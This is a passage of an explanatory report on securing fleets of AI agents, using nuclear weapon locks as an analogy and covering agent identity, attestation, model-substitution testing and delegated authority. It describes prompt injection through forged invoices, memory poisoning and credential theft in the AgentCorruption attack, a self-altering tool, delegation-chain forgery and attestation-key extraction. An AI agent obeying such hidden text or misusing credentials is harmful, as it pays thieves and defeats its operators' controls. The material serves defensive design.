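The best-known story about nuclear codes isn't really about PALs. It concerns Minuteman, a long-range missile in underground silos in the United States, and a panel in the control centres from which crews launch it. Three kinds of code often get confused:

| Code | What it does | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| PAL code | Allows someone to arm a warhead or bomb | Several places, including encrypted copies at air bases |
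| Launch unlock code | Makes a missile accept its crew's launch command | For Minuteman since 1977, in the launch order from higher command |
| President's authentication code | Shows the Pentagon that an order comes from the president | On a card that the president or a military aide carries |

*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that technicians unlock the PALs on warheads for silo and submarine missiles before mounting them. These PALs protect the warheads in storage and transit but play no part in the launch.

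Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a prominent critic of nuclear command. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) describes his conversation with Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, who believed he had personally seen to the installation of locks on Minuteman missiles. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him that the locks were there but that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set them all to 00000000. The crews' checklist required them to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit.

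Blair's story spread widely in 2013, and Congress asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military said nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. According to Commonplace Facts, the military also said that a crew must first enable the missile, and two control centres must then command the launch with codes they don't keep on site.

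Blair (2015) replied by citing the manuals. The 1973 edition instructed crews to leave the eight code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. To enable the missiles in a launch, a crew member turned a separate switch, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. Strategic Air Command replaced the panels in 1977, and the 1978 checklist told crews to insert an unlock code. Blair also quoted the command's history for 1977, which records a plan to remove "the launch enable code" from the control centres and have higher command send it with the launch order.

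The Air Force's denial could be literally true. It may have counted only real launches, or regarded eight zeros as the resting position of the switches rather than a code. But the denial still seems misleading, because according to the history Blair quotes, Strategic Air Command removed the code from the control centres, so it must have been there. Blair has much better evidence than the Air Force on the main point, which is that crews had everything they needed to enable their missiles until 1977. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist quoted in Commonplace Facts, also thinks Blair is right that the command resisted technical safeguards.

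Kennedy's order, NSAM-160, covered weapons in NATO commands and did not apply to Minuteman, although some popular versions of the story have the Air Force evading the order. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials were still putting off a decision on locks for that missile in August 1963.

Money was part of the reason for the 1977 change. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crew members, each working more shifts, so it decided to let one of the two on duty sleep. This weakened the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons, and the new code made up for it.

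If Blair is right, McNamara believed for about 40 years that the lock worked, when it kept nobody out. A diagram of the system would not have revealed the problem, because it would have shown the lock in its proper place. To discover it, someone had to ask a crew what they dialled, or try to enable a missile without a code from outside.

### What a correct code leaves open

Once a weapon receives the right code, it is ready for use, whatever the sender's reasons. The president's authentication works much like the aircraft challenges described earlier. A duty officer reads out some letters, and the president gives the matching response from the card. A match is evidence that the order comes from whoever has the card, who may not be the president. Bellovin notes that Jimmy Carter's codes once went to the dry cleaner's, and that the FBI accidentally took Ronald Reagan's after a gunman shot him.

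Even perfect proof of identity would not show that an order was lawful or sane. Under US doctrine, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, finds that the defense secretary mainly gives advice and that a determined president could bypass him. He also concludes from 2017 Senate testimony that the military had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted on a bad order. Officers could refuse, but they would have to rely on their own judgement, and a disastrous order may not be obviously mad.

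One argument for leaving the decision to one person is that a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack. Another is that an enemy might hope to paralyse a larger group by killing one of its members. Requiring any additional approval brings back the always/never dilemma at the top of the chain of command.

Unlock codes also give a president little control once crews have them. In a limited strike, Blair and his co-authors write, crews can receive a selective unlock code that works only for certain missiles and targets. But a president who expects to lose contact has reasons to send more, including codes for back-up strikes or a universal code that unlocks every missile. If the president changes his mind, the crews still have working codes. To replace them, the NSA has to issue new ones, and people must carry the codes and equipment to each base and submarine. This often takes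 a full day at a missile base, and some submarines may need days or weeks to return to port.

Blair and colleagues argue that no command system can offer both full flexibility in war and full protection against unauthorised launch, and that the United States should therefore rely less on limited strikes. Their policy conclusion is open to dispute, but the technical problem also arises outside nuclear war, because senders lose control of a code once they send it.

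### A lock for the invoice fleet

The invoice company could copy the basic arrangement by taking the bank token away from its agents. Each agent would still read invoices and prepare payments, but a separate payment gateway would hold the token. The gateway would send money only when it received a release code from the finance system, and each code would work once, for one amount and one account. A hijacked agent could then request a payment but not make one. In the AgentCorruption attack, a chat agent handed over credentials that it could fetch from its own machine. If an invoice agent did the same, the thief could only request payments.

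Bellovin advises computer security specialists to find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it. In a weapon, this is a circuit that must work before the weapon can explode. In the invoice company, it is the instruction to the bank, so the check belongs in the gateway rather than in the agent's system prompt, which hidden text in an invoice may lead the model to ignore. The company must also make sure there is no other path. If agents can edit the supplier register, an attacker can get one to change a supplier's bank details, and the gateway will approve payments to the new account. A coding agent with a command line is harder to secure this way because it can do damage through hundreds of different commands.

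The flight sensors check for the acceleration of a launch, which a stolen warhead on a lorry would not go through. The gateway could similarly require a delivery record from the warehouse before paying for goods. This would stop some payments that had a valid code, including many to shell companies that never deliver anything.

The company could copy the tamper response by having the gateway refuse requests from any agent whose system prompt no longer matched the approved hash, then rebuilding the agent before letting it back. But an attacker who couldn't steal money might still stop every payment by altering all 2,000 prompts. An army would much rather lose the use of a weapon than see an enemy fire it. A company may be less willing to leave its suppliers unpaid for a week, so it would need a quick way to rebuild agents.

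None of this helps if the codes are badly managed. For agents, the equivalent of a code of eight zeros would be a release code in a shared settings file, or a finance system that approves every request automatically. In a related failure, intruders in 2023 used a Microsoft signing key that still worked two years after its planned retirement. A company can test for such faults with little effort. Once a week, it could send the gateway three small payment requests, one with no code, one with an expired code and one with a code for a different account, and confirm that all three fail.

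### Where the comparison breaks down

People rarely, if ever, have to approve a nuclear launch, whereas the invoice company has 100,000 payments to approve each day. Even at ten seconds per payment, which is hardly enough time to read an invoice, the work would take 278 hours, or about 35 people working eight-hour days. The company would soon be tempted to issue broad codes, such as one that covers every payment below €5,000 for a month. Such a code would work like the universal unlock code, and a hijacked agent could use it until someone withdrew it. It would be better to let software issue codes for routine payments to known accounts and have people check the rest. If 1% of payments needed two minutes each, about four people could do it.

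A weapon that fails to work in a war might leave a country undefended, but most of the company's invoices can wait until tomorrow. The company can therefore favour "never" much more strongly than Lemnitzer could, and hold back any payment that looks doubtful. That policy wouldn't suit agents that run a hospital's equipment or a power grid, where a delay can also do serious harm.

Agents are also easy to copy. A stolen warhead is missing from its bunker, and the thief can't turn it into ten. But an operator can start hundreds of agents from the same files, and a thief can copy a token without the owner noticing. Counting agents therefore reveals much less than counting warheads. Single-use release codes also matter more for agents, because any copy of a reusable code would work as well as the original.

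PALs and agents differ most in the input they accept. A PAL accepts a short number, and no choice of digits can alter the weapon's target or purpose. An agent reads whatever strangers send it, and that text can change what it tries to do while its software stays intact. Even the most careful lock can then work correctly and still approve a bad request. If an agent copies a thief's account number from a forged invoice, and the finance system issues a release code for that account, the gateway will find that everything matches. The code protects the money only if the finance system takes the account number from a register that neither the agent nor the invoice can change.

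## How can an operator tell which agent is acting and whether its software is unaltered?

The payment gateway that holds the bank token has to identify which agent is requesting money. Many operators couldn't tell which agent made a request, because their agents share a login.

A service account is a login for software instead of a person. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that hurriedly launches a procurement agent on an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke the purchasing rules. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data clean-up, and the finance system approved the change automatically. Investigators have to reconstruct what happened from chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs. If other programs still used that account, or a thief had copied its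 password, their log entries would carry the same account name as the agent's.

Other agents use a person's login. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls this the most pressing security threat to agents. Members of the foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, know of private equity firms whose assistants read email and files while logged in as a partner, and of insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The response gives no figures, but NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* also describes the practice as common.

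If all 2,000 invoice agents shared one account, the bank's record of a €4,900 payment to a stranger would contain the account name, the time and the amount. The company couldn't tell which agent sent the payment, whether a thief did, or whether two bad payments came from the same agent. To block one agent at the bank, it would have to block them all. Network addresses might narrow the search, but the company couldn't identify the agent if no system had recorded its name. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warn in their guidance of compromised agents that approve payments and still look legitimate in audit logs, and they recommend a distinct identity for every agent.

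### Workload identity

The company could give each agent its own password, but it would have to store 2,000 passwords where the agents can read them, and anyone who copied one could pose as that agent. Workload identity avoids stored passwords by relying on what the platform can observe about a running program, or workload. The best-known standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, and SPIRE is software that implements it. For an invoice agent, it works like this:

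1. An administrator registers a rule. For example, a process that runs from a certain software image, under a certain user account, on certain machines, gets the name spiffe://invoices.example/payer/0417.
2. Each machine runs a small SPIRE helper program. The helper proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The invoice agent asks the helper for an identity and presents no password. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking, what image it came from and which user account it runs under.
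4. If these match the rule, the agent receives a private key and a certificate, which is a short file, signed by the server, that ties the name to the matching public key. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and the helper replaces them before they expire.
5. When the agent connects to the payment gateway, both sides contribute fresh random numbers, and the agent signs the exchange with its private key. The gateway checks the certificate and the signature.

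A copied certificate is useless without its private key, whereas the thieves who stole Drift's tokens needed nothing else to use them. NIST recommends a similar fix for ordinary tokens, called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the client to show that it holds a particular key. A thief who copied both the certificate and its key could use them until the certificate expired, and an attacker who still controls the agent can wait for the helper to deliver the next certificate.

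The result is only as precise as the rule. If the rule covers every process under the user account "payer", all 2,000 agents get the same name. The same problem arises when employees run agents on their own laptops under their own accounts, because the operating system identifies only the employee. NIST suggests putting such agents in a sandbox, which also lets the platform identify them separately from the employee. Anyone who can edit the rules or who steals the server's signing key can create any number of valid agents.

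### One name per agent or per task

In November 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, discussed a confusion in existing practice between a piece of software and one running copy of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on the meeting and gives the example of an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task. The service the subagent contacts may need information about the software, the running copy, the parent agent or none of them.

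The OpenID Foundation separates five identities that security reviews often merge. In the invoice fleet they would be roughly:

- code: version 3.2 of the payment software;
- instance: the copy numbered 0417, started at nine this morning;
- context: the system prompt and configuration it runs with;
- holder: whichever process has the credential;
- subject: the accounts department, for which the agent acts.

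An agent that logs in as a partner or a claims adjuster has merged the holder with the subject.

A lasting name for each agent lets the company suspend number 0417 alone and compare its payments over several weeks. A new name for each task limits a stolen credential to one invoice and ties each payment in the log to its invoice. Task names also suit short-lived agents, such as those described in Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, which run for minutes and serve several principals within one task. A server can easily issue 100,000 names a day, which is just over one a second. But if the company used only task names, an agent with a poisoned memory would start every task with a clean record. The company should therefore put the task name under the agent's name, as in payer/0417/task/88213, and name subagents in the same way.

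Lasting names can also expose an agent's user. Flanagan worries that different services could match the agent's name and piece together what its user is doing, such as looking for a new job or managing an illness. This hardly matters for supplier payments, but a personal assistant should probably use a different name with each outside service, and only its operator should be able to link those names.

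### Remote attestation

SPIRE's helper relies on the operating system for evidence, and an intruder with full control of the machine can make the operating system report whatever they want. Remote attestation gets its evidence from hardware instead.

Many servers contain a security chip called a trusted platform module. As each piece of software loads, the machine computes its hash and passes it to the chip, which combines it with the value it already holds:

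new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash procedure and ‖ means joining two strings. The value resets to a fixed number when the machine restarts. Software can then add to it but can't set it directly. If an intruder has altered a component, the final value, called a measurement, will be wrong, and nobody knows a practical way to find further input that would correct it.

The check itself is a challenge and an answer:

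1. The verifier, a server that the company trusts, sends a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the random number and the measurement with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The machine returns the signed statement with a list of what it loaded.
4. The verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip, that the signature is valid and that the random number is the one it just sent. It recomputes the measurement from the list and compares each hash on the list with the company's approved versions.
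5. If everything matches, the verifier lets the machine have its credentials.

An infected machine can pass the challenge on to a clean one and return its answer. Bryan Parno called this the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008). In the usual defence, the measured software creates a new key pair, and the hardware signs the public key along with the random number. The gateway then accepts only payment requests signed with the matching private key. An infected machine could still relay the attestation, but without that key it couldn't sign a payment request.

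Newer processors from Intel and AMD can attest a single virtual machine and encrypt its memory, so that the cloud provider's own software can't read it. Nvidia's recent data-centre processors offer attestation too, which matters because the model runs on them. These protections are weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that sign attestations, which an attacker can use to sign false ones. A company that rents its servers therefore still depends on the provider's physical security and staff.

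The measurement also describes the software only as it was when it loaded, so it doesn't change if an attacker exploits a bug in the running program. Restarting agents every night removes some intruders, but not those who have written to the agent's memory. Some products also monitor agents after they start. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines controls on the running agent with optional hardware monitoring.

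### What the measurement should cover

Conventional attestation covers the operating system and the program. But two agents with the same program and model can behave very differently if their system prompts differ, and the OpenID Foundation points out that existing identity frameworks can't express this difference. It recommends that operators keep an inventory of the model's origin, libraries, connected tools, base prompts and the text files that guide the agent.

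| Part | How often it typically changes | What a matching hash establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every few months | The agent loaded the approved model |
| Libraries, settings and message template | Every week or so | The agent loaded the approved versions |
| System prompt | Every few days or weeks | The standing instructions are the approved ones |
| Tool definitions | Whenever a supplier updates a tool | The description is the same as at approval |
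| Stored memory | With every task | The memory is the same as at the last saved copy |
| Invoices and tool results | At every step | Nothing, because nobody approved them in advance |

A model's weights are large but easy to check by hashing. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Hashing it at two gigabytes a second takes 70 seconds, which is acceptable when the agent starts but not before each payment.

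Many system prompts contain the date or the user's name, so their hash changes whenever those values do. The company should hash the fixed text and handle the inserted values separately.

Hashing tool definitions would have caught the random-fact tool from Invariant Labs, which changed its own description after installation. But someone has to review each change. A company with 30 tools that each change once a month has to review one change a day, and a bored reviewer may approve everything. The hash also covers only the description. If the tool runs on a supplier's server, the supplier can change its code without changing the description.

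For stored memory, the company can instead chain the entries, so that each contains the hash of the one before and the signature of the process that wrote it. Anyone who later edited an old entry would break the chain. In the AgentCorruption attack, the researchers added new entries using permissions that the role really had, which would have left the chain intact. But if the memory service had required a signature from each writer's own key, the log would have shown a public chat agent as the author of another agent's memories, which is easy to notice. A chain doesn't help when the invoice agent reads a deceptive email and writes the false note itself.

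The OpenID Foundation also asks whether an agent keeps its identity after an update. It seems best to keep the agent's name, so that its history continues, and to record the new measurement beside it. The company should then remove the old version from the approved list, or an intruder could reinstall it to exploit a flaw the update fixed. Even if the agent's measurement matches the list, the approved model could still contain a backdoor.

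### When the model runs at another company

Many operators rent their model from a provider. The invoice company can attest its own servers, prompts, tool definitions and memory, but it receives the model's decisions as text that the provider has labelled with a model name. Providers' methods of authenticating their customers are often crude too. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation noted that most providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who has it.

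An operator cannot tell from a model's name whether the system behind it has changed. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made its models' answers worse over several weeks. One fault sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. No attacker was involved, and customers still saw the usual model name.

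An operator can test a rented model by comparing a sample of its answers with a sample from the original weights. The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) typically detected an altered model 77% of the time with about ten answers per prompt, which comes to 250 requests for 25 prompts. The paper applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had released. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests on text alone are unreliable at detecting subtle changes, or a provider that substitutes the model for only some requests. Such tests also can't detect a hidden trigger that none of the test prompts contains.

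A stricter check is to run the same input through the model again and compare the outputs. An exact comparison is unreliable because an unaltered model can still produce a different output: servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects how the arithmetic rounds. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that one prompt, sent to a model 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced 80 different answers. With modified arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test the modified version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

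Other methods allow for the rounding. In *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025), the provider saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of output. A checker then runs the finished text through the model, which is faster than generating it, and checks that the values approximately match. In tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) needs no fingerprint if the provider and the checker share the random numbers used to pick each token. In tests, about 300 tokens were enough to identify a compressed model almost perfectly.

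If each invoice took 2,000 tokens of output, the fleet's TOPLOC fingerprints would fill about 1.6 gigabytes a day. If the company rechecked a random 1% of payments, it would almost certainly catch a provider that used a different model for one payment in a hundred the same day. But an intruder at the provider who swapped the model for only ten payments would have about a 90% chance of escaping detection. Random checks are therefore much better at catching cost-cutting by a provider than targeted attacks.

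All this rechecking requires the weights, so it suits models that anyone can download. For a closed model, the provider could in principle supply a cryptographic proof that it ran particular weights, without revealing them. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving one model call for each of the company's 100,000 daily payments would require about 1,040 machines running continuously.

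Hardware attestation adds far less computing overhead. In a 2024 benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that turning on the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 processors slowed most requests by less than 7%. Cai and colleagues regard such hardware as a practical answer to model substitution. Apple uses attestation at large scale in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024. Apple publishes measurements of the server software in a public log, and its devices send requests only to servers that attest to running a listed version.

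An operator can get an attestation only if the model's provider offers one. For a closed model, someone must also link the hash of its weights to a model that an outsider has examined. Otherwise, the attestation proves only that the weights haven't changed. Without an attestation, the operator can still compare the model's answers this week with last week's, which would reveal many changes but not whether the provider intended them.

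### NIST's concept paper

In February 2026, the US standards agency published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper is mainly a list of questions about what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should be permanent or change with the task, and whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisations. Other questions cover what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper mentions SPIFFE as "one way" to identify agents.

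Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, responded that every agent needs a unique identifier tied to specific hardware, software and organisational boundaries. In *NIST and AI agents*, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) explain that the password-manager company 1Password treats attestation and enrolment as separate problems. The distinction is useful because a machine can prove exactly what it is running before anyone has decided whether it belongs in the fleet. In comments to NIST summarised by Kotz, two industry coalitions asked for records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

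The OpenID Foundation made its criticism in reply to CAISI's parallel request for information. It argues that many of the risks are "failures of trust governance" rather than failures of token formats or encryption. By this it means lists of trusted parties kept by hand, unsigned tool descriptions, manual key registration, and weak ways to revoke keys. Its members had seen agents using tokens that lasted four months, nearly 2,900 times SPIRE's default lifetime. The foundation wants signed, machine-readable statements of which issuers and tools to trust, and systems that refuse access when a check fails.

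The Storm-0558 intrusion supports the diagnosis, since the token format worked as designed but Microsoft had failed to retire a key. The remedy deserves a little more caution, because the foundation's main example is its own standard, OpenID Federation. A company that names only its own agents can decide for itself whom to trust, so it has less need of a shared system until its agents deal with suppliers' agents. NIST's concept paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first stage, so the project may not soon address the area where the foundation sees the largest gap. Governance also matters inside a company, because once the gateway accepts only approved software, an attacker will look for whoever can add to the approved list.

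NIST's August post drew on the comments and repeated much of the same advice against shared logins, permanent keys and broad access. On 15 September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. The practice guide, with worked examples built in NIST's laboratories, will take longer. NCCoE is the NIST centre in charge, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and still describes the project as a potential one.

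### A forged invoice

Suppose the invoice company's agent 0417 passes every check. Its certificate is 20 minutes old, its measurement matches the approved list, and the provider has attested the model. The agent then reads a forged invoice that a thief has emailed in a real supplier's name, and asks the gateway to pay it.

The attestation still passes, because it covers the agent's software and the invoice is only something the agent read. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares agent identity to knowing who is knocking, which doesn't settle whether to open the door. Identity helps later, when the thief already has the €4,900 and the supplier complains that it wasn't paid. The company can then find the agent that made the payment, recover the prompt and memory it was using, and search for other agents that read mail from the same sender.

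## How can an agent prove that someone entitled to do so authorised its action?

Agent 0417's certificate shows the payment gateway which agent is making the request. The gateway also needs evidence that a principal entitled to authorise the payment ordered it, and that the order covers this supplier and this amount. The agent's own assurance is weak evidence, because a hijacked agent would say the same. The usual solution is for the agent to present a credential it could not have made itself.

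### Delegated access with OAuth

People once had to give an application their password for an online service if they wanted it to use their data there. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application gets far more access than it needs, and the owner of the data cannot limit how long that access lasts. To cut off one application, the owner has to change the password, which cuts off all the others too. A thief who breaks into any of the applications also gets the password.

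OAuth replaces the shared password with an access token. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to an authorisation server trusted by the site and approves the request. The server issues a token to the printing service, which presents it to the site. The token is valid for a limited time and only for the kinds of access listed in its scope, such as "read photos".

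Suppose Ana, an accounts manager at the invoice company, lets agent 0417 pay suppliers for her. The simplest method is to give the agent Ana's token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* calls this kind of arrangement impersonation, because services cannot distinguish the agent from Ana. If Ana's token also lets her approve new suppliers, the agent can approve them too. The gateway can't set a lower limit for the agent than for Ana, and if the agent pays a stranger, the log will show that Ana made the payment. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that unmodified OAuth pushes operators towards either impersonation or broad, permanent keys, because OAuth's designers assumed that a person would be present to consent and that authority would pass only once, from one client to one service.

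Token exchange also supports delegation, which keeps the two identities apart. The agent sends the authorisation server a token for Ana and a token for itself, and receives a new one that names both. Its main fields might be:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | ana@invoices.example | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| act | payer/0417 | The agent acting for her |
| scope | payments:create | The kind of access |
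| aud | gateway.invoices.example | The service that should accept the token |
| exp | 15:00 today | When the token expires |

The server signs the token, so the agent can't edit it. Ana's original token can also contain a "may_act" field that lists who may act for her, so the server can refuse anyone else.

The scope in this example is still broad, since "payments:create" covers any supplier and any amount. A 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more precise permissions, such as a payment of a specific sum to a specific account. But only the authorisation server can narrow an OAuth token, as *AIP* (2026) points out, so an agent has to go back to the server each time it passes on part of its authority.

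### Macaroons

In 2014 Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, credentials whose permissions any holder can narrow but not widen. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a hash procedure that takes a secret key as well as a message. Anyone with the key can compute the result, but nobody knows a practical way to compute it without the key or to recover the key from it.

The issuer begins with a secret key k and an identifier:

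s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

It then adds restrictions one at a time, using each result as the key for the next:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

For one invoice, the company's finance system would compute:

1. s₀ = HMAC(k, "payment 88213")
2. s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier = 5521")
3. s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ €5,000")
4. s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "date = 5 December 2026")

The agent receives the identifier, the three restrictions in plain text, and s₃, but not k or the earlier results. When the agent requests a payment, the gateway, which also has k, recomputes the chain and compares the last result with s₃. If they match, the gateway checks that the payment meets every restriction, then pays the account listed for supplier 5521 in the company's register.

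Suppose hidden text leads the agent to request €9,000. If the agent changes the limit in the second restriction, the result the gateway computes no longer matches s₃. If it deletes the date restriction so that it can pay tomorrow, it needs s₂, which it never had and can't work out from s₃. It could add the restriction "amount ≤ €9,000", but the gateway would still enforce the lower limit.

Agent 0417 can, however, narrow the authority it passes on without contacting the finance system. To let a subagent pay a €1,200 instalment, it computes s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "amount ≤ €1,200") and gives the subagent s₄ but not s₃.

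The example needs a few more safeguards. A thief could use a copied macaroon, so the finance system should add the agent's name as a restriction for the gateway to compare with the certificate. The gateway must also record that it has paid 88213, or the agent could spend €5,000 repeatedly until midnight. The finance system has to set the important limits itself, because a hijacked agent with s₀ would not add them.

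Any service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key k, which also lets it issue macaroons. *AIP* therefore recommends macaroons for simple cases within a single organisation or group whose checking services all trust each other. The gateway and the finance system fit that description, but an outside bank doesn't. The company could use digital signatures for the bank instead, because the bank could check them without the secret key.

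### Authority through several agents

Ana might ask a planning agent to clear the month's invoices, and the planning agent might delegate each payment to a second agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the link to her order can be lost. The planning agent summarises the task and gives the second agent only part of it. The second agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The service receiving the request can authenticate it but cannot connect it to anything Ana ordered.

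To make that connection, the company needs a delegation chain with an entry for every handover. Each entry should record:

- who gave the authority and who received it;
- which actions it covers, on what, and up to what limit;
- the task it is for;
- when it expires;
- the hash of the previous entry, and a signature.

Even a complete chain doesn't limit anyone's power by itself, because recording a chain is different from narrowing the permissions along it (*Bounded Agents*, 2026). A service also has to calculate what the chain permits. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's authority as the intersection of all the unexpired permissions along the chain. If Ana may pay up to €50,000 and approve suppliers, the planning agent may pay up to €5,000, and the last agent may pay up to €10,000, then the last agent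 can pay up to €5,000 for Ana and can't approve suppliers. Tallam notes that existing access-control software usually considers only one member of the chain, most often the latest caller.

Standard token exchange has the same limitation. A token can record a chain of actors by nesting one "act" field inside another, but Jones and colleagues instruct services to ignore the earlier actors when deciding on access. The authorisation server can also issue a token that names only the user, in which case the record of actors is lost.

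An attacker who controls an intermediate agent may be able to combine two delegation chains. Suppose the agent handles one job for Ana and another for someone else. It sends the authorisation server Ana's token from the first job along with an actor token from the second. Both tokens are valid, and the standard doesn't require the server to check that they belong to the same job. The server may then sign a token recording a delegation that never took place, and an investigator would have little reason to doubt it. The "may_act" field limits who can act for Ana, but not which job they can act on.

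Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose giving each workflow a fixed identifier. In the strictest versions, every agent also signs a proof of its own step that builds on the earlier proofs. A hijacked agent could still misuse its own key, but it couldn't forge another agent's step. *HDP* (2026) proposes keeping the whole history in one token that a service can check offline.

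An earlier proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), uses three tokens. The first identifies the user and the second describes the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which contains references to the other two (such as their hashes), the agent's limits and an expiry time. An attacker can't attach a user's delegation to a different agent, because the reference to the agent's token wouldn't match. The proposal extends login standards that many services already use, but it focuses on the first handover, from a person to an agent.

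None of these is an established standard for long chains. The June version of the Prasad draft expires on 17 December 2026. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), a draft on agents acting for users, expired in February. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace an action back to the person who started it.

### Two experiments with delegation chains

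In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a chain of agents to handle invented medical claims. A client started each claim, which passed through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each sender signed its request with its own key. A separate record used an HMAC to protect the original terms, such as the maximum amount and the beneficiary.

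The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including changed amounts, reused requests and an extra agent in the chain. In the remaining attack, the researchers expanded the permissions that the patient's agent had given the hospital's agent to include approving reimbursements. The check accepted this because it compared the list of participants but not their permissions. This test covered only one component, and an outsider without the HMAC key couldn't have made the same change in a complete request.

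A second, more serious weakness was that all the agents that created or checked the record shared one HMAC key. The researchers had the hospital's agent raise the maximum from €120 to €9,000 and recompute the HMAC with its legitimate copy of the shared key. The agent then signed the request with its own key, and the insurer's agent accepted everything. A macaroon would have prevented this, provided that only the issuer and the insurer had k, because the hospital's agent would have had only the last result in the chain.

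Processing time and data size aren't much of an obstacle. The full set of checks took a median of 5.1 milliseconds, not counting network delays, and the data came to 3.9 kilobytes. For 100,000 payments a day, that would be about eight and a half minutes of processing and 390 megabytes of data.

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) puts a central service in charge of the chain. The service is ordinary software with no language model, so hidden text can't manipulate it. It signs each handover it allows and rejects any that would give the next agent more authority than the previous one had. It also checks each agent's calls against a list of permitted operations, and each output against a list of permitted types. A further check uses a language classifier to assess whether the subtask still fits the user's original purpose.

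On a benchmark of 516 scenarios, the combined checks caught every attack and blocked no legitimate work. But an intruder who took over the central service could sign any chain, so the company would have to protect that service as carefully as the key that signs its certificates.

### Signed purchase mandates

Online payment companies have begun to use signed orders for shopping agents. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal. In that version, the signed records are called mandates.

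If the customer is present, the merchant signs a cart listing the exact goods and price, and the customer then signs it, typically with a key on her phone. The agent can't alter the cart without invalidating the signatures. If she expects to be away, she signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, for example, for two concert tickets under €200 by Friday, and the agent buys them when it finds a match. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

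A signed cart is strong evidence that the customer authorised that purchase. An intent mandate is weaker evidence because it leaves some choices to the agent. A seller could hide text on its page that leads the agent to buy €199 seats behind a pillar, and the purchase would still satisfy the mandate. If the customer complained, the mandate would show what she had permitted, but not whether someone had misled the agent.

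The invoice company's purchase orders could serve as signed carts if its buyers signed them. Rent, electricity bills and emergency repairs often have no purchase order, so the company would need another rule for them.

### AIRGuard

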